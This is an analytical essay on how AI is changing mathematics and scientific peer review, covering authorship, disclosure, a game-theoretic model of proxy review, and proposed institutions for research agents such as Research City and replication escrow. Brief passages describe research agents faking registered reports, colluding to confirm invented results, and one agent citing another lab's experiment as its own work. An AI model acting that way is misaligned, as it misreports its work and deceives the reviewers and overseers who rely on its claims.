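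Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that mathematicians have always differed in their motives. Some solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems. He belongs to the second group and didn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong.

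Others put more weight on the results. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully digested (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). In his view, people can build on a machine-checked theorem whether or not they understand its proof. Nguyen's employer has a stake in AI mathematics, but the point holds regardless. Number theorists have proved many results on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form is true, and a proof of either would remove the condition from the results that depend on it. András Juhász of Oxford likewise argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be more public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, and that nobody should keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar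 way of working.

The value of a solved problem therefore depends partly on whether other work needed the answer. If it did, the result is useful immediately, even if nobody understands the proof. But if the problem mattered mainly because attempts to solve it generated new ideas, a proof nobody understands may remove the reason to look for those ideas while offering little else.

A different reply concerns how mathematicians themselves are rewarded. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees in the second of the two responses that understanding matters most, but notes that departments count papers and citations, and judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, disputes the medallists' claim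 that the profession nurtures its students and ideas with great care. He recalls that Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, heard while looking for a job that "people did not hire women". Doğan's reply suggests that stopping the companies' race would still leave mathematicians with paper and citation counts, which were already a poor proxy for understanding, though neither reply shows that the race is harmless.

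### The view from the start of a career

People without permanent jobs depend most on that measure. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to tell their department about the difficulties AI was causing, so they wrote a questionnaire for their fellow students. It spread well beyond MIT, and *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) contains anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions in at least five countries.

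About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters said the pace of AI had reduced their motivation to do research. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, yet more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the competition to publish, as one would expect if employers count papers and rivals can write them faster.

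The survey spread from person to person, and people who were worried about AI had more reason to answer it, so 70% is probably too high for early-career mathematicians in general. People who say they are less likely to stay may also still stay. But almost everyone answered when the Riemann hypothesis was still open and before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, so the same people might give gloomier answers now.

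### Whose name goes on the proof?

A mathematical paper's listed authors have usually both found the proof and taken responsibility for it. With AI, the finder and those responsible can be different. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The model produced more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents, and proved that more than 66% of the points the hypothesis concerns lie where it predicts, up from the previous record of about 42%. Mathematicians then read the argument and condensed it into a readable form.

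In the Leiden Declaration, Alper and colleagues hold that credit and responsibility belong to people, not the model, and that AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the human labour behind a result. That labour includes the published mathematics, often uncited, on which developers trained the model. Most conferences also do not accept AI systems as authors.

*Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Anthropic's practice records more accurately what found the proof, but if an error turns up a year later, no one may be able to question the model about it, because the company may have replaced it. OpenAI's practice names an organisation that can answer for the work, but it also gives the company the credit and hides which of its employees, if any, understood the result.

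The disagreement is easier to resolve if papers separate the record of who did what from the award of credit. *Clarus* (2026), by Guo, Chen and colleagues, proposes a system that divides a project into small tasks and attaches evidence to each, including who or what carried it out, the files produced and the result of an audit. A reader could see that an agent proved a lemma without having to decide whether the agent deserves credit for it. The developers have tried the system only on a demonstration paper, and even with a complete log, a hiring committee would still have to judge how much each task was worth.

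### Bans, disclosure and responsibility

Some mathematicians would like to keep discovery for people, but a rule requiring this would be nearly impossible to enforce. An author can work through an LLM's proof and rewrite it in their own words, leaving no trace of its origin. Detection software examines only the prose. The rule would also be hard to define. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, uses LLMs to find references, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem.

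An agreement among companies would not be enough either. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that anyone with access to current models can set them to work on a famous problem, so people will do it whether or not mathematicians approve. AI use in mathematics is already common. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. *Quanta* reports that the share was about half by late November. These figures count only authors who disclosed their AI use, so some of the increase may reflect greater honesty, and a ban would give authors a reason to stop disclosing it.

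The computer scientist William Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure instead (Kretschmer, *On AI Disclosures*, 2026). Editors can't verify a disclosure any more easily than they can enforce a ban, but disclosure gives authors less reason to lie, as long as they don't lose credit for answering honestly.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) suggests that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should give no credit for any part that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. Researchers would get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Evaluators wouldn't need to find out who used AI, but they would have to decide what an AI system could have done, and the answer changes every few months. Work that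 took a student three years might earn her almost no credit by the time she applied for a job. A model may also reproduce a proof easily only because it was trained on the published version.

Responsibility is a more stable basis for credit, because it doesn't depend on how a result was produced or on what the latest model can do. Alper and colleagues would hold human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their results and for citing earlier work properly. That responsibility could also discourage people from publishing whatever an agent produces. If a correct paper earns its author one unit of credit and a wrong one carries no penalty, the author gains by publishing everything. If a wrong paper loses the author three units, publishing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, and an author who can't judge that chance has a reason to check the work or leave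 it unpublished.

The penalty works only if someone finds the errors, and in experimental fields many of them never appear in the manuscript. In mathematics, by contrast, once the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof, its author takes almost no risk by vouching for the logic. The author still has to answer for whether the formal statement means what the author says it means, whether the paper credits the people whose ideas it uses, and whether anyone can explain why the result is true. If mathematicians gave credit for those things, the people who work out what 17 million lines of Lean contain would get a large share of it.

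## Can a field get stuck rewarding acceptable papers over discoveries?

An author who spends an extra month checking a result gains little if reviewers can't tell the paper from an unchecked one. When authors submit more papers, reviewers have less time to check each one. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu and colleagues combine these two pressures in a game-theoretic model and show that a field can settle into rewarding papers that pass review easily, even if its members would prefer more discoveries.

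### Authors and reviewers respond to each other

Authors in the game choose between two kinds of research. In acceptance-oriented research, they plan the work around what reviewers are likely to reward. In exploratory research, they accept more uncertainty about whether reviewers will recognise the contribution. Reviewers choose between careful review, in which they work through the argument and check the claims that matter, and proxy review, in which they rely on signs of merit that are quick to judge, such as polish, a familiar structure or an automated score. People and AI systems can do any of these. For example, an LLM that reads the code and finds a contaminated test set is doing careful review, while a professor who skims the abstract and the results table is doing proxy review.

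Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that are proxy reviews. An author's extra payoff from choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory research is:

α + βy

Here α is the extra payoff when every review is careful, and β is how much it grows as proxy review goes from nonexistent to universal. A reviewer's extra payoff from choosing proxy over careful review is:

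γ + κx

When every author explores, the extra payoff γ is the value of the time saved minus the value the reviewer places on getting the verdict right. This payoff grows by κ as acceptance-oriented research replaces exploration, because reviewers then face more papers, or papers that take longer to check.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the game with these numbers, in units where one acceptance is worth 1 to an author:

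| | Acceptance-oriented | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chance of acceptance, careful review | 45% | 65% |
| Chance of acceptance, proxy review | 65% | 45% |
| Author's payoff if all reviews are careful | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Author's payoff if all reviews are proxy reviews | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Scientific value of an accepted paper | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The payoff from acceptance-oriented research is 0.10 lower than from exploration when all reviews are careful and 0.30 higher when none are, so α is −0.1 and β is 0.4. The payoffs are equal when proxy reviews make up 25% of the total (y = 0.25). Authors start to switch to acceptance-oriented research above that share, while most reviews are still careful. The threshold is this low because acceptance-oriented research has half the cost of exploration. With equal costs, it would be 50%.

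For reviewers, γ is −0.2 and κ is 0.4. They start to prefer proxy review once more than 50% of authors do acceptance-oriented research.

### Two stable outcomes

The game assumes that people gradually adopt whichever practice is currently better rewarded. If fewer than 50% of authors do acceptance-oriented research and fewer than 25% of reviews are proxy reviews, careful review rewards exploration, the workload stays manageable, and both shares fall towards zero. If both shares are above these thresholds, they rise until both reach 100%.

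In the second outcome, no one gains by changing alone. A single author who returned to exploration would earn 0.25 instead of 0.55, and a single reviewer who returned to careful checking would lose 0.2. Either would gain only if enough people in the other group changed too.

When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on how far each share is from its threshold and on which group adapts faster. Liu and colleagues tried 1,681 evenly spaced starting points. Of these, 532 led to careful review when authors and reviewers adapted at the same rate. The number rose to 642 when reviewers adapted four times as fast as authors and fell to 462 when they adapted a quarter as fast. These counts aren't probabilities, since nobody knows where a real field would start.

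Reviewers accept 65% of submissions in both outcomes, but the accepted value per submission is 0.65 × 1.0 = 0.65 with careful review and 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 with proxy review. With proxy review, the field loses 40% of the value while publishing the same number of papers, so the loss does not appear in its acceptance figures.

The loss comes from the assumption that an accepted exploratory paper is worth more than an accepted acceptance-oriented one. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, the proxy outcome would produce a value of 0.78, and authors and reviewers would behave the same way. To know whether a stuck field is worse off, someone would have to measure the value of its papers without relying on review scores or acceptances.

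Making papers easier to produce can also eliminate the good outcome. Suppose acceptance-oriented authors use research agents to submit two papers for every one from an explorer. Even if every reviewer is careful, these authors earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploration, so explorers switch to writing for acceptance. In this case, both starting points that Liu and colleagues tested led to proxy review. The total accepted value per researcher would be 0.78, higher than the original 0.65, because two weaker papers are together worth more than one good one. That total leaves out the time people spend reviewing and reading twice as many papers.

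### How far to trust the model

None of the numbers was estimated from data. To measure β, researchers would have to send comparable exploratory and acceptance-oriented papers to both careful and proxy reviewers. To measure κ, they would have to randomly vary reviewers' workloads and record how much each reviewer checked. ICML's 2026 experiment did neither, because it randomised only the rules about LLM use.

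The trap also depends on both β and κ being positive. A conference could bring κ down to zero by finding enough new reviewers for every new paper. With κ at zero, both tested starting points led to careful review.

In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe a similar loop that doesn't depend on authors changing the kind of research they do. In their model, authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and submit to an elite journal only if the chance of acceptance is high enough to justify the burden of submitting. If the benefit of acceptance is five times that burden, they submit when the chance is above 20%. When reviews become less accurate, weaker papers get a better chance, so more authors submit. The extra papers overload the best reviewers or force editors to use less suitable ones, and accuracy drops again.

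Two different models produce such a loop, which makes it more plausible, but Bergstrom and Gross have not estimated its strength either. They also find that less accurate review harms authors and reviewers, but could help or harm readers.

### Audits

One way out of the trap is to audit a randomly chosen share a of submissions by guaranteeing them careful review. If the audit decides whether a paper is accepted, the author's extra payoff from acceptance-oriented research becomes α + β(1 − a)y. In the example, if a is above 75%, this payoff is negative even when every ordinary review is a proxy review. Authors then return to exploration, the workload falls, and reviewers return to careful review. Auditing half the papers would only raise the share of proxy reviews among ordinary reviews at which authors abandon exploration, from 25% to 50%. That could keep a healthy field from getting stuck,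 but it would not free a field that already is.

ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions, so auditing 75% of them would mean more than 14,600 audits. If each took one working day, the conference would need about 65 full-time auditors for a year. Liu and colleagues also assume that the auditors are extra people. If a conference took them from its existing volunteers, the remaining reviewers would have more work and more reason to use proxies.

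Penalties could reduce the number of audits needed. If an author whose paper fails an audit loses the value of one acceptance on top of the rejection, the threshold in the example falls from 75% to 50%. But careful reviewers also reject 35% of exploratory papers, so the penalty would punish many honest authors. A fairer rule would penalise specific faults, such as invented data. Auditors would need code and logs to find many of these faults.

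### Rewards for careful reviewers

A conference could instead reward careful review with money, recognition or privileges. In the example, a reward above 0.2, in the units of the reviewers' payoff, makes careful review the better choice for reviewers even when every author does acceptance-oriented research. The conference would have to give out more rewards as more reviewers became careful. Bergstrom and Gross note that some journals have experimented with cash payments. Reviewer recognition schemes also exist.

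It is harder to tell which reviews deserve the reward. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people disagreed substantially about the quality of reviews. Ratings of reviews at ICML also partly reflected how long the reviews were. A conference that rewarded reviewers based on such ratings might get longer reviews instead of more checking.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes that people or organisations that run research agents earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and use those credits to submit their agents' papers. An operator who wanted to submit ten times as many papers would have to supply about ten times as much reviewing. Törnberg has built this rule into MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents, but reports no results from it. He acknowledges that the credits could encourage superficial reviews and keep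 newcomers out, and suggests having others review the reviews.

Another approach is to reserve careful review for fewer papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that peers first rank papers by short summaries, called gists, and that only the finalists get three full reviews. One peer can sort ten gists in about an hour, and each gist goes to twenty peers, so the first stage takes about two hours of reading per paper. A full review takes two hours. If a third of papers reached the final, the average submission would need about four hours of reading, compared with six if every paper got three full reviews.

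In a simulation that gave both methods the same number of hours, sorting gists had a hit rate of 0.81 at the cutoff, compared with 0.76 for scoring them one at a time. But the simulation assumed that a gist shows a paper's quality as well as the full paper does. In practice, an unsound paper can have an excellent summary. Sorting gists is a form of proxy review, so it leaves time to read the finalists carefully but gives authors a reason to write papers that sort well.

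### When a temporary reform lasts

A temporary reward for careful reviewing can have a lasting effect if it changes enough behaviour before it ends. Liu and colleagues modelled a field that began with 80% acceptance-oriented authors and 80% proxy reviews, and gave careful reviewers a reward of 0.3. When the reward ended after 42 units of model time, the field went back to proxy review, but when it ended after 43, the field continued to recover without support. These units don't correspond to months or conference cycles.

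Solving the equations for this case shows that organisers could easily end the reward too soon. The share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research first rises from 80% to about 97%, because authors keep switching to it until proxy reviews fall below 25%. By time 42, only about 2% of reviews are proxy reviews, but almost 90% of authors still do acceptance-oriented research. Organisers who looked only at the reviews would conclude that the reform had worked. If they then ended the reward, the workload would push reviewers back to proxies before enough authors had changed. A conference would therefore have to track both authors and reviewers.

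### Code, logs and registered reports

Requiring code and logs would make careful review more accurate and could make it quicker. In the example, halving the time that proxy review saves would break the trap, as long as reviewers have some work to do even when all authors explore. Operators of research agents can produce these records easily. For instance, the Clarus system from Guo and colleagues links every subtask to its output and audit result. But thousands of pages of logs would give reviewers more to read, so review would get quicker only if software could find the relevant parts. The LLM audits described earlier also wrongly flagged many clean projects, and someone would have to investigate those.

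With registered reports, a journal accepts a study before anyone has seen the results, provided the researchers follow their plan. Acceptance doesn't depend on how impressive the results are, so Liu and colleagues expect registered reports to reduce β. They would have AI systems compare the final paper with the plan, while people judge whether any changes were justified. For theory and open-ended research, where a fixed hypothesis makes little sense, researchers could commit to milestones instead.

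The early decision can count against unusual ideas. Research agents create another problem, because a registered report is useful only if the authors haven't seen the results. An agent can run a computer experiment overnight and then present it as a plan. A journal could prevent this by withholding the test data until it has approved the plan, or by running the final experiment on its own computers. This kind of cheating would be much harder to prevent in experiments on public data.

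Liu and colleagues name registered reports as a precedent but haven't simulated them, or the bounties and lotteries described below. The idea that any of these would move a field out of the trap is still a hypothesis.

### Bounties and lotteries

Replication bounties pay independent researchers to test published claims. In Liu and colleagues' proposal, authors list their main claims and say how someone could test them. Others earn a reward for reproducing a result, finding a decisive counterexample or documenting a correction. Confirmations and refutations must meet the same standard of evidence. Forecasting markets have predicted replication results with some success, so one could help decide which claims to test.

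Authors' rewards could also depend on independent confirmation. In the example, an extra reward of more than 0.3 for confirmed exploratory work would make exploration the better-rewarded choice, even in a field of proxy reviewers. If audits covered half the papers, an extra reward of 0.1 would be enough.

But even heavy replication did not stop careless laboratories from taking over in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Bounties may fail in the same way if employers still hire the people with the most impressive totals. Bounties could also draw researchers towards claims that are easy to test. Liu and colleagues would leave conceptual work, which often has no clear test, to expert judgement.

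Lotteries address the luck that already affects decisions near the cutoff. Reviewers first remove the proposals or papers below a quality threshold, and a random draw then chooses among those they can't reliably rank. The split decisions in NeurIPS's 2021 experiment suggest that reviewers can't reliably rank many papers near the cutoff. Choosing among these by lottery would lose little information, and authors would have less reason to polish a paper already in the draw.

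A lottery is also easy to exploit if entries take little effort to produce. If 200 proposals qualify for 50 grants, an operator whose agents wrote 20 of them can expect five grants, while a researcher who wrote one has a 25% chance of a grant. The organisers would need to limit entries per operator.

### Research City funds proposals before the work

Whoever runs a large population of research agents can set the funding and review rules directly. Asaria and colleagues did this with Research City, their system of about ten thousand agents. Its labs contain a few hundred lead agents, called principal investigators, each with its own memory, record and approach to research. A person, called the mayor, controls a pool of credit for computing time.

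The mayor starts a funding round by publishing a brief, a budget and a deadline, and chooses which labs to invite. Each principal investigator in those labs either writes a proposal or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges separately score every proposal. One considers whether the method would support the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the budget, and each funded principal investigator then directs about a hundred agents.

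Some principal investigators are sceptics, who propose to repeat or refute earlier results. They compete for the same grants as everyone else and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Their grants don't depend on whether the claims they test survive. In the author-reviewer game, this would make exploration and checking more attractive. But all proposals have to satisfy the same three judges, so agents could learn to make their proposals acceptance-oriented instead of their papers.

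In the first rounds, the labs submitted around 150 proposals, and a few dozen became projects. The mayor had asked only for better methods of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The labs chose to study "growth", building a larger model from a small trained one instead of from scratch. An early paper found a small benefit but left open whether to count the computation used to train the small model.

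A lab not involved in that work then proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and include this cost. It reported that the grown model needed about 30% less computing to match the quality of one trained from scratch. The gap between the two methods was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among the three from-scratch runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The experiment's design could still be flawed. Several labs tested the claim without communicating and did not all reach the same answer, so the mayor opened another round to settle it.

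It is encouraging that a lab with no stake in the first result questioned its accounting. But the papers had received no outside review, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with other ways of organising agents that use the same amount of computing, such as letting agents share the pool without grants or reviews, or having a central planner assign the work. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell whether the institutions helped or whether so many agents would have found the result anyway. Asaria and colleagues cite a small precedent with 16 agents, in which a network with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents on the same budget.

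The plan is to score Research City's papers with LLM reviewers and have people read only those above a threshold. The reviewers could distort the scores by favoring text like their own and by missing the same errors the AI writers missed, so people should also read a random sample of the papers below the threshold.

### Paying for work that others can reproduce

Research City rewards promising plans, whereas Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, propose rewarding results and reproductions. In their design, agents from different organisations analyse the same data and post their models, settings and scores on a shared board, so others can see which approaches have been tried. When one agent reproduces another's result under the same conditions, both earn a reward, which gives agents a reason to document their results well. The designers could use machine learning to adjust the rewards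 as evidence accumulates.

Paying agents to reproduce results would, like rerunning a paper's code, catch invented numbers but not a contaminated test set. If agents are paid only for successful reproductions, they have a reason to pick results they expect to hold and no reason to look for errors. Paying equally for a well-documented refutation would correct this.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose making part of a researcher's payment depend on replication. When a finding starts to earn money from licences or patents, software would hold back part of that money in escrow. The market would then offer an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment, and the researcher would receive the held money only if the replication succeeded. If the replication failed, anyone building on the finding would get an automatic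 warning.

The incentive to work carefully grows with the share of the money held in escrow. Suppose a finding earns 100, and a sound finding replicates 90% of the time and a careless one 20%. With half the money in escrow, a sound finding earns 95 on average and a careless one 60. If careful work costs an extra 50, careless work is still more profitable. With all the money in escrow, a sound finding earns 90 on average and a careless one 20, so careful work becomes worthwhile. But the researcher then gets no money to live on or to fund the next experiment until the replication is finished. Tomašev and colleagues note that a related scheme, in which institutions put up money to guarantee their negative results, would favour wealthy institutions for the same reason.

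Escrow also works only for findings that earn money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest rewarding basic research years later, when its importance is clearer, although they acknowledge that nobody has an objective way to measure that importance. *Traxia* (2026) proposes bounties for open questions. An agent or institution posts a question and stakes some of its reputation, which goes to an agent whose answer passes review. The poster has 14 days to dispute the answer, and a panel of people settles any dispute. MACC, the escrow scheme and Traxia's bounties are all proposals, with no results showing how agents would respond.

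### Collusion, early winners and floods of proposals

Two agents could defeat MACC's rule by confirming each other's invented results. The risk is greatest when one operator secretly controls both. Tomašev and colleagues would choose auditors at random for the escrow scheme, hide the researcher's identity from them, and have each auditor commit to a verdict before seeing the others' verdicts. If 10% of auditors belonged to a dishonest group, one random auditor would be corrupt 10% of the time, but three would all be corrupt about 0.1% of the time. Random choice wouldn't help if honest auditors ran on similar models and missed the same error.

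Enforced rules seem to work better than instructions. Asaria and colleagues cite simulated markets in which enforcement cut severe collusion among LLM agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. But rules cover only the channels the designers thought of. Research City banned messages between certain agents, but the ban could not prevent what happened when an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

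Early grants also lead to later ones if judges can see a principal investigator's record, which is the Matthew effect again. Research City's design therefore adds a lottery for proposals near the funding line whenever judges can see reputations. Asaria and colleagues have not settled how wide the lottery band should be, or whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success. Hiding all records would remove the advantage of early winners, but judges could not then recognise an agent that had cheated before. Törnberg warns that promoting reviewer and editor agents for past performance can likewise concentrate power in an established group.

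There can also be too many proposals to judge. According to *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, researchers typically spend several weeks or months preparing a proposal, which discourages them from writing many. An agent needs very little time, and one small call for proposals in Research City drew almost a hundred. The operator could charge a fee, but that favours labs that already have credit. Limiting the number of proposals per lab encourages operators to create more labs, and discarding weak proposals after a quick check is another form of proxy review.

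Research agents make it possible to test such rules before a conference or funder adopts them. Törnberg proposes giving identical populations of agents the same tasks and computing power under different rules, then comparing how many planted errors they catch and how many of their results others can replicate. The same experiments could randomly vary the agents' reviewing load and record how many claims they check, which would directly estimate κ for those agents. The estimate might not carry over to human reviewers, who have other work to do and can refuse to review.
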